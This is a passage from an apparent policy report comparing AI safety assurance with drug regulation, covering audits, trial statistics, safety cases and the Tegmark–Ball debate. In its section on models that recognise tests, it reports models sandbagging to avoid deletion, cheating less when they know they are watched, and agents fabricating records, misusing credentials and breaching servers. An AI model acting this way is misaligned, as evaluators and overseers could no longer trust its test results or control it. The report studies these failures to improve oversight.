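Embedded evaluators might notice problems that a yearly audit would miss. An evaluator working at OpenAI in July could have asked why testing had resumed after agents took over a shared service. Under a voluntary arrangement, however, the company could have ignored the question. Four days after Amodei's essay, twenty organisations raised this objection in a letter to the Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech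 companies will allow them to", and that audits must be mandatory and independent.

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence on whether it matters who pays the auditor. Factories there traditionally chose and paid their own. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and their factories polluted less. Because several rules changed at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Illinois forbids making an auditor's pay depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

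### What different levels of access reveal

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, each giving auditors more access than the last. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude | What the audit could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks or a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | Standard tests found no evidence of a given dangerous ability | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
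| 2 | Months; a partial view of the model's workings, samples of training logs, incident records, staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years; weights, training data, internal messages and the right to examine any decision | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
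| 4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records from the hardware, surprise visits, several independent teams | The company is complying even if it has tried hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged the third and fourth not yet feasible. Even an audit costing several million dollars a year would cost much less than training a leading model, so shortages of expertise and trust are probably bigger obstacles than money.

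An auditor who can only query a model sees only its answers. If the model refuses a dangerous request, it may lack the ability to help, or its safeguards may be blocking an ability it has. Testing the model without its safeguards helps to separate these possibilities. With access to the weights, an auditor can also retrain the model to try to draw out a hidden ability, or examine its internal workings for signs that it is performing below its ability. Training records and staff interviews can show whether the developer reported all its test results and whether managers overruled the safety team.

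The second level still relies on sampling. Suppose a developer ran 1,000 safety tests and misreported five of them. An auditor who checked 50 at random would have about a 23% chance of finding at least one of the five. Checking 300 would raise that to about 83%. The FDA improves its odds by choosing sites where fraud would matter most, as it did with Campbell. An AI auditor could similarly start with the tests that a release decision depended on.

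An audit can also be accurate but examine the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may examine a well-controlled flagship product while the greater danger lies in an internal research model, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A company may also change a filter or give a model a new tool after the audit, or it may protect its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, review it again after major changes, and continuously monitor whatever changes fastest. Illinois requires only a yearly audit, though its law doesn't stop a developer from agreeing to more.

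### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to limit auditors' access. Wider access can make theft easier, and Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers. An auditor who works for several companies might carry ideas from one to another. Export controls may also prevent foreign auditors from seeing some information.

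Most audits don't require the auditor to remove anything from the developer's premises. Auditors can work there on computers the developer monitors, and the developer can share its most sensitive records with only a few people under strict confidentiality terms. Companies negotiating a merger already use similar "clean teams" to study each other's secrets. Illinois allows a developer to require on-site review and to restrict note-taking and copying. Overly strict restrictions could stop an auditor from keeping enough evidence to defend an unfavourable finding.

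Software may eventually let testers examine a model without seeing it or showing the developer their test questions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with PySyft, which runs the tests inside a protected part of a chip. Keeping the questions secret is useful because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. The two organizations have so far used PySyft only on small models that are not in commercial use.

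In medicine, companies give the FDA their manufacturing methods and unpublished data, and an official who leaks a trade secret commits a crime. Secrecy therefore restricts the public much more than the regulator. Christopher Morten and Amy Kapczynski, whom the AI Now Institute cites, argued in 2021 that the FDA could and should publish more of its confidential data so that outside researchers could check its conclusions. Illinois protects secrets more than the FDA does, since the developer's own auditor may be the only outsider who sees the full evidence.

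Security is a strong reason not to let many people copy a model's weights, but a much weaker reason to stop a state official from reading an unredacted audit report in a locked room, or an auditor from interviewing the engineer who silenced an alarm. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors sometimes do. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. The new body would set standards for audits and could revoke the accreditation of auditors who failed to meet them.

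## Safety shown by testing

An auditor with full access can confirm that a developer ran its tests honestly and reported every result, but this does not show that a model that passes the tests is safe. Medicines regulators judge safety mainly from randomised trials, which depend on conditions that AI developers can only sometimes reproduce.

### What a randomised trial shows

Patients who take a drug often get better or worse for reasons unrelated to it. To isolate the drug's effect, researchers randomly assign some patients to take the drug and others to take a placebo or the standard treatment. Random assignment makes the groups roughly similar in age, diet, genes and other factors, including those nobody has thought to measure. If the groups later differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the drug is the likely cause.

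A trial measures only a difference between groups, so the choice of comparison group matters. Merck could dispute the early evidence against Vioxx because it came from a trial with no placebo group.

Researchers also have to define a harm before they can count it. They can define liver damage, which shows up in blood tests and follows a course that doctors know well. Carpenter and Ezell point out that cancer medicine has a subfield on the damage that cancer drugs do to the heart. AI has no such body of knowledge for most of the harms that worry regulators. An unaffected comparison group may also be hard to find. If a model filled a country's news with convincing fakes, even people without access to the model would read them. Vaccine trials have a milder version of this problem because vaccinated children protect their neighbours, so researchers sometimes randomise whole villages instead of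 individuals.

Even good trials miss harms that are rare, slow or confined to people who weren't in the trial. The antibiotic chloramphenicol, on sale since 1949, causes an often fatal failure of the bone marrow in roughly one patient in 30,000. It also killed newborn babies, whose livers could not break it down, and doctors recognised this only in 1959. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages. A controlled trial showed in 1953 that DES didn't work, but it could not have revealed the drug's worst effect, a rare cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. Researchers found the link in 1971, in daughters who had been babies at the time of the trial.

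### The rule of three

Suppose that *n* patients take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm. If the true rate of the harm is *p* and the patients are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

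*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true rate of a harm were higher than 3/*n*, fewer than one in 20 trials of size *n* would find no cases of it. This is what statisticians mean when they see no cases in a trial and say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

Under what doctors call the rule of three, a complication that has not occurred in n patients probably has a rate below 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. After 60 operations without a complication, a surgeon can claim only that the complication rate is probably below 5%. The rule also shows how large a trial must be. Researchers would have to treat about 90,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing one case of bone marrow failure caused by chloramphenicol.

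The limit is weaker for small groups within a trial because the rule applies to each group separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If a clean trial of 3,000 patients included 150 people over 80, the limit would be 1 in 1,000 overall but only 1 in 50 for the over-80s. A clean result is also weak evidence of safety if nobody looked carefully for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers searched and how long they followed the patients.

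Many of the harms a drug can cause also occur without it. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the researchers could have concluded that the rate of such problems was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 of the patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added a comparison group.

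Applied to an AI model, the rule gives the following limits.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate is probably below | Failures this permits in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautiously treating such a limit as the best estimate can lead to worse decisions. Suppose an old drug kills 0.5% of patients and a new one has killed none of 300. The rule puts the new drug's limit at 1%. A regulator who took that as its actual death rate would keep patients on the old drug, which may well be more dangerous. The article recommends combining the test result with other knowledge, such as how similar drugs behave. An AI regulator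 could do the same for a small update to a familiar model, but would have much less prior information about a new one.

### Why clean tests can mislead

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, random draws from the situations a model will face later. Test designers rarely have such a sample. Suppose 1% of real requests are of an unusual kind on which the model fails 5% of the time. That amounts to 500,000 failures in a billion uses. If the designers never thought of that kind of request, the model may pass all 30,000 tests, and the rule will give an upper limit of 100,000 failures. The tests may not be independent either. If the 30,000 are rewordings of 300 basic questions, they may provide little more evidence than 300 tests would.

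In December 2026 OpenAI said it wanted to know whether its models behave as intended "across far more situations than we can ever test", but its fixed tests cover problems it already knows about. In November, Anthropic criticized many safety tests for consisting of a single request, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026). A model that refuses a harmful request at first may comply after a user rephrases it several times or slowly changes the subject.

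Developers also hire people to attack their models, which is called red-teaming. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that regulators run on banks, which check whether a bank would survive an imagined crisis. Officials ran such tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but did not imagine a large enough fall in house prices. Red-teaming also cannot provide the number required for the rule of three. OpenAI now gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour in its models, and the agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. The company acknowledges that these searches don't show how often this misbehaviour occurs in ordinary use.

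Real attackers also search for failures, so a model's failures, unlike a drug's side effects, can become more common because someone wants them to. If a model fails on 1 in 10,000 random attempts, someone who makes 30,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. A program can make that many attempts for little money, and a competent attacker will learn from each refusal.

The acceptable number of failures depends on how much harm each one does. Users could probably tolerate 100,000 rude answers in a billion. But if each failure gave a capable group the missing step in a plan to start an epidemic, even one might be too many. The table shows that ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure.

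### Models that recognise tests

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests. The cars met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times that limit on the road. AI models can also often detect tests, although in most cases nobody designed them to.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given a random record of each kind, the models would rate the test record as more test-like 76 to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older models. Chinese models went from having almost no such ability to nearly matching American models within a few months, according to *Like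 US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

A model may detect that it is being tested without its answers showing this. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau found in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) that the internal activity of six open-weight models differed between tests and ordinary conversations, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had detected a test. They also report that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model because its answers referred to being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

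Evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is more mixed. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test and found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a very tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 faced a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

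Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen in which six OpenAI models respected warnings less often in a test than in roughly similar cases from real programming work. The gap was 10 to 37 percentage points. Many of the models had guessed wrongly what the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in the task.

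These results suggest that a regulator could not correct for test recognition by adjusting every model's score by the same amount, because the size and even the direction of the error vary from one model to the next.

In the earlier approval example, a tenth of new models were dangerous, safe models passed a test 95% of the time, and the regulator approved a model after two independent passes. The table shows how much less reliable approval becomes if dangerous models pass more often because they recognise some of the tests.

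| Chance that a dangerous model passes one test | Passes needed | Safe models, out of 900, that pass them all |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 | 812 |
| 50% | 3 | 772 |
| 80% | 10 | 539 |
| 90% | 32 | 174 |
| 95% | No number is enough | None |

At 90%, the regulator would reject more than four-fifths of the safe models. But it would probably receive no applications, because at 0.15 per test a developer would expect to lose money. Even 32 passes would be enough only if the passes were independent, and a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it.

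Patients in medical trials usually know they are being tested, and this can affect how they feel. Researchers make the dummy pill look like the drug so that both groups have the same expectations. The equivalent for AI is a test that looks just like real use, which gets harder to build as models improve. Volkswagen's deception came to light after researchers drove the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer release a model to a small number of users and watch what it does, much as drug trials expand in phases.

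### A randomised trial of AI assistance

The AI study closest to a drug trial randomised potential users of a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. In the summer of 2025 they spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, working on tasks that involved a harmless virus.

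The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. As in a good drug trial, the researchers registered their main measurement in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

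The main measurement was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that this result is weak evidence by itself. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial assuming success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Their 95% confidence interval for AI's effect ranges from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 5% to 10%.

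The other measurements suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues devised a further analysis, in which they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not quickly turn beginners into competent virologists.

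The study is much weaker evidence about the worst case, and the researchers warn against using it that way. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the work harder. But they were beginners at using AI, with four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. A trained biologist with specialised software might gain far more.

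The result also goes out of date quickly, because models improve and people get better at using them. The models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make fewer such errors. The paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, and developers had released stronger models by then.

Medicine partly solves this problem with trials that keep running while treatments are added and dropped. Britain's RECOVERY trial compared several COVID-19 treatments with one shared control group, and showed within about three months that the steroid dexamethasone saved lives. A standing trial of AI assistance could add new models in the same way. Each model would still need weeks of testing, and the trial would need far more volunteers than Hong and colleagues had.

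### Capability scores as surrogate endpoints

Developers can test a model's knowledge of virology in an afternoon, so most decisions rest on scores from such tests. These scores are surrogate endpoints, measured in place of the outcome that matters, which is how many more people could make a biological weapon. Nobody can measure that outcome directly. Even the laboratory trial used a surrogate, since its participants made a harmless virus.

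A surrogate can be badly misleading even when it seems obviously relevant. After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors gave many of them encainide or flecainide, which suppress the irregular beats. A trial published in 1991 compared the drugs with placebo in about 1,500 of these patients. Sixty-three patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 on placebo, because the drugs improved the surrogate by suppressing irregular beats but killed patients in another way.

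Capability scores can also misstate how much a model would help someone in practice. The models in the laboratory trial had done very well on written biology tests, some of them better than experts, yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be because experts write the test questions and can tell when an answer is wrong, which beginners often can't. Beginners may also learn manual skills better by watching someone else. In this case the scores overstated the models' usefulness. Scores could understate it if a model deliberately did badly on the test, or if an attacker gave it better tools than the testers had.

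Medical researchers check a surrogate by seeing whether, across several trials, the drugs that improve it most also help patients most. AI researchers could run laboratory trials with models that have different scores and see whether the higher-scoring models help beginners more. The 2025 trial can't provide this comparison because participants switched freely between models. Any link between scores and help to beginners might also weaken once developers started training models to score well on the test.

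Until someone does that work, a low score is probably more informative than a high one. A model that cannot answer basic virology questions, even when its developer has tried hard to make it answer, is unlikely to help a beginner much, but one that answers them all may or may not help. Anthropic had this difficulty with its quick biology tests.

### Whether tests need a causal theory

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that better tests would not solve the problem, because nobody understands AI models well enough to know what a test result means. Their argument has four steps:

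1. A safety test is useful only if its results carry over to cases nobody has tested.
2. A causal theory is what justifies that inference. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. In the same way, pharmacology tells researchers which traits, such as body weight, affect a drug's action, and therefore which patients a trial should include.
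3. Nobody has such a theory for deep learning, the method behind today's leading models. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no one can interpret well.
4. Regulators therefore can't choose representative tests, and a good score doesn't tell them how a model will behave in new situations.

They illustrate this with a talking toy. A regulator gives it a mix of safe and dangerous requests, and it refuses all the dangerous ones. By accident, every dangerous request contains the word "help" and none of the safe ones does. The toy may have learned only to refuse requests containing "help", in which case it will answer a child who asks for bomb-making instructions without using that word.

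Medicine is a difficult case for the second step, because regulators approve drugs that nobody can fully explain. Doctors used aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain and inflammation. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it works. Stanovsky and colleagues concede that approved drugs have unexplained side effects, and say that regulation needs only the best theory available at the time. For lithium, that theory was very limited. Doctors knew the kidneys remove it and that too much is poisonous, which helped them choose doses, but not why it calmed patients. They could rely on the trials mainly because later patients resembled those in the trials and took the same substance.

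This suggests that a regulator can do without a detailed theory if the tests are a fair sample of later use. Tests of AI can sometimes meet that condition. Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise patients' records. Without knowing how the model works, it could draw 3,000 records at random from the past month and have doctors check the summaries. If they found no serious errors, the rule of three would put the rate of serious errors below about 1 in 1,000. That limit would also hold next month if the model and the mix of patients stayed the same.

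Stanovsky and colleagues anticipate the suggestion that tests could represent real use. They reply that developers adjust a model until it passes, and that the model then relies on accidental patterns in the test, as the toy did. This is a strong objection to a fixed set of questions that developers reuse, but it is much weaker if the hospital draws new records for every version, as each drug trial enrols new patients.

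Testing on new samples does not solve the problem of attackers, or of a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Last month's requests may include nothing like the one that leads to a disaster. An engineer who understood why a model refuses to help build a weapon might be able to judge whether a new kind of request would get around the refusal. Where that understanding is missing, Stanovsky and colleagues want a person to oversee every high-risk use, and warning labels on other uses. Human oversight makes sense for a medical device, because the doctor in charge wants the patient to live, but it offers little protection against misuse of a general-purpose model, where the person in charge may be the attacker.

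## Safety shown by argument and calculation

Nobody can run thousands of trials in which an AI system escapes human control and count how many end in disaster. Some advocates therefore want developers to estimate the probability of such a disaster and explain their reasoning. A quantitative safety claim is a developer's claim that the probability of a specified harm is below a specified number.

### Tegmark's demand for a number

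In October 2023, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, proposed to US senators that Congress require a licence before anyone deploys a highly capable general-purpose model (*Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*). The developer would bear the burden of proof, and auditors would check that the expected benefits outweigh the risks. He proposed a stricter rule for "uncontrollable" AI, meaning systems that far exceed people at virtually all mental tasks. Nobody could get a licence to develop one until "we can be absolutely certain" that the safeguards are sufficient. His general rule resembles the way the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, but no drug could meet the stricter rule's standard of absolute certainty.

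In a late 2025 debate with Dean Ball, which appears in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark argued that AI companies should meet the same standard as drug companies. Drug companies have to measure how often each side effect occurs and how much good the drug does, and experts with no money at stake then decide whether to approve it. For AI, he would begin with "one very light requirement", a good quantitative case that a new model won't overthrow the US government. Under his proposal, translation software would face almost no scrutiny, while a system that designs DNA would face a lot. He expects that nobody could yet make the case for superintelligence, and he would accept a wait of 20 years.

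He also thinks such a rule would change how companies spend money. By his rough estimate, leading AI developers spend about 1% of their budgets on safety, far less than drug companies spend on trials. A drug company's safety researchers help it reach the market before its rivals, whereas an AI company may see its safety researchers as slowing it down.

In May 2025 Tegmark told the Guardian that AI companies should calculate the "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system. He named it after Arthur Compton, a leading physicist in the wartime atomic bomb project. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might set off nuclear fusion in the air's nitrogen and burn up the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the burning gas would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Compton had told her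 he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

This story is a weak basis for a probability. Buck published it 17 years after the event, and Bethe later denied there had been any real chance of ignition. In a 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues compared the energy the gas would gain with the energy it would lose, which gives a margin of safety rather than a probability. The physicists also had well-tested equations for the main processes, but nobody has equivalent equations for how a superintelligent system would behave. Even with good equations, a calculation can be wrong if it leaves out a process. In 1954 American weapons designers expected about 6 megatons from a test at Bikini Atoll and got 15, because they had assumed one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost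 nothing.

Tegmark has tried to calculate part of his constant himself. He said in the debate that he and three students had studied the most popular plan for controlling superintelligence, in which people supervise a chain of AI systems that each oversee a slightly stronger one. In their most optimistic scenario, he said, it failed 92% of the time. Their paper, "Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" (2025), reports more varied results from games in which a weaker language model tried to supervise a stronger one. When the gap was large enough for the stronger player to win about ten of every eleven ordinary contests, the paper estimates that supervision would succeed 52% of the time in a debate but only 9% in a war game. The answer therefore depends heavily on which game most resembles the real problem, which nobody knows.

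### Ball's objections

Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubted that a company could make the case Tegmark wants, because nobody can prove a negative. He said aviation officials ask a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as that a turbine blade meets a standard for its metal, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. Regulators have no similar list of parts for a general-purpose model. Tegmark replied that a government can set the acceptable overall failure rate and let companies decide how to achieve it.

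Ball also doubted that an AI regulator would limit itself to catastrophic risks. If the Supreme Court voted only on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, he would not support the law but would not be particularly worried by it. He expected that a real agency would also have to consider job losses, and that established businesses and professions would use it to block competition. Tegmark agreed that this could get very political. He proposed starting with the single requirement about overthrowing the government and arguing about the rest later, but he did not say how to stop Congress from adding more requirements.

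Rules can also preserve the assumptions of the time when they were written. Ball gave the example of the FDA, which he says built its system around average results in large groups of patients. Scientists now know that two people's cancers may need different treatments. Ball expects AI standards to develop from experience over a decade or more. Tegmark said this approach had worked for cars and fire, but that a mistake with superintelligence might leave nobody able to learn from it. Ball conceded that lawsuits handle such risks badly.

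Most of their disagreement was about evidence. Ball opposed a California safety bill in 2024 but supported a milder one in 2025, partly because OpenAI's o1 model had since shown that AI could reason step by step. After that, he could describe how a model might help someone make a virus, but he said he had seen no equally concrete account of how AI would cause human extinction. Tegmark answered that thalidomide's makers could not have explained in advance how a nausea pill would damage a child's limbs.

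Ball suspected that developers would not release a model that seemed able to overthrow a government, and would probably call the authorities instead. The events of 2026 only partly support him, because a developer can't withhold a model for dangers it doesn't know about. OpenAI held back a model that had performed badly in safety tests, but in July it took days to notice that its agents had broken into another company's servers.

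The host asked Tegmark and Ball for the probability of disaster. Tegmark said over 90% if the United States continued without anything like an FDA for AI, and Ball said about 0.01%. Cognitive Revolution's host reports that Ball later said he had made up his figure on the spot because he considers the whole concept unserious. An agency would learn almost nothing from two such numbers without the reasoning behind them.

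### The evidence medicine asks for

The FDA approved clozapine in 1989 for people with severe schizophrenia whom other drugs had not helped. Doctors already knew that it caused a dangerous loss of white blood cells in about 1% of patients, some of whom died. The manufacturer could not have proved that the drug was safe, and the FDA did not ask it to. The agency allowed sales because clozapine helped many people who had no good alternative, on condition that patients had weekly blood tests.

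Drug companies do quantify harms and benefits, as Tegmark says. But the manufacturer's figures for clozapine came from counting patients, while a figure for losing control of AI would be a prediction about something that has never happened. Since the early 2010s, FDA reviewers have used a standard written framework that covers the disease, the existing treatments, the benefits and the risks, and they reach a judgement in words rather than reducing a drug's merits to a single number.

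Thalidomide, which Tegmark mentions repeatedly, supports testing more than calculation. (He told Ball that it had injured more than 100,000 American babies, far above even the usual worldwide estimate.) A manufacturer calculating the risk of birth defects in 1957 from what it knew would probably have produced a very low number. Studies in pregnant animals or a careful follow-up of a few mothers could have revealed the danger without any theory of its cause.

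### Breaking a harm into steps

When engineers cannot test something enough to show that it is safe, they have three main ways to argue that it is. They can estimate the risk step by step, write a structured argument, or prove mathematically that a certain failure cannot happen. A hypothetical hospital pump shows how these methods differ. Each hour, an AI system proposes a dose of a painkiller. A software limit blocks doses that are too high for the patient's weight, and a nurse checks the dose on a screen.

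In a risk model, the hospital lists the steps that lead to an overdose and estimates the chance of each one, given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the AI proposes a dangerous dose in 1 of every 1,000 treatments. The software fails to block 1% of these, and the nurse misses 1% of those that get past the software. The chance of an overdose is then

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001,

or 1 in 10 million. The hospital could estimate the first number from a sample of patient records, the second by testing the software and the third by giving nurses practice cases. It would never have to observe 10 million treatments.

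A risk model for frontier AI has similar steps. A group must want to start an epidemic, gain access to the AI, get help from it that they could not find elsewhere, make the pathogen and release it. Developers can test some of these steps but must rely on expert opinion for others. If each of the five estimates is too low by a factor of two, their product is too low by a factor of 32.

The Forecasting Research Institute published estimates of this kind in 2025, based on a survey of 46 specialists and 22 people with good forecasting records. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of practical problem-solving. With stronger safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell back to 0.4%. Most of those surveyed expected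 AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute found that a model had already done so.

### Safeguards that fail together

The hospital calculated its figure of 1 in 10 million by assuming that the software is no more likely to fail when the nurse does. But both may rely on the weight in the patient's record. If a clerk types 90 kilograms instead of 50, the software will allow too high a dose and the nurse's screen will show it as normal.

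Suppose that each safeguard still fails 1% of the time, but that a tenth of those failures come from a cause they share. The shared cause then defeats both safeguards in 0.1% of cases. Each also fails separately in 0.9% of cases, so the chance that both fail is about

0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108,

or roughly 1 in 900. An overdose now happens in about 1 of every 900,000 treatments, which is more than ten times the hospital's first estimate. The table shows what happens if the hospital adds another safeguard that has the same weakness.

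| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 1,000 |

The third safeguard makes almost no difference, so the hospital would do better to have someone weigh the patient again. Nuclear engineers have used this kind of calculation since the 1970s. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled all but one of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators.

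OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection around the company's models. If one fails, others are meant to prevent or limit the harm. The layers include training a model to behave well, confining it and monitoring what it does. A model that can tell when someone is watching might pass its behaviour tests and also hide its plans from the monitors. OpenAI cannot calculate the overall risk by multiplying the layers' failure rates until it knows how often one weakness would defeat several of them.

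The calculation may also be wrong as a whole. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in "Probing the Improbable" (2010) that for very small risks, the chance of a flaw in the argument can matter more than the risk the argument calculates. Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, but there is a 1% chance that its reasoning contains a serious mistake, in which case the true risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then

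0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 10,000. The developer could not bring it much lower by refining its original estimate, but it could by having other people look for the mistake.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear industries already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that companies and governments could use them to govern frontier models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument should be defensible, meaning that it can withstand criticism.

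In its safety case, the hospital might claim that the pump is safe enough for adults on one ward. Three smaller claims would support this: the AI rarely proposes a dangerous dose, the software blocks nearly all of those, and nurses catch nearly all of the rest. For each claim, the hospital would give its evidence and list its assumptions. It could include the risk model's numbers, but it would also have to explain why they apply to this ward. If two of the claims relied on the same patient record, a critic could see this and check whether an error in the record would undermine both.

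In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several kinds of argument that an advanced AI system is safe. A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even if it could do harm. The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops working as models improve. Anthropic had this problem when its models began to pass its quick tests of biological knowledge. Without the first argument, a developer has to rely on controls or on the model's good behaviour, which are harder to establish.

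British offshore law has required safety cases since the early 1990s, following a 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform that killed 167 people. Safety cases do not always prevent accidents. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but a 2009 review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that it was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the work largely as paperwork. An AI developer that has already announced a launch date might also assume that its system is safe and treat the safety case largely as paperwork.

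### Formal guarantees

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof of what a system will do, or a proven limit on the probability that it will do something harmful. David Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including Tegmark and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out a programme for applying such guarantees to AI in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024). A guarantee needs three components.

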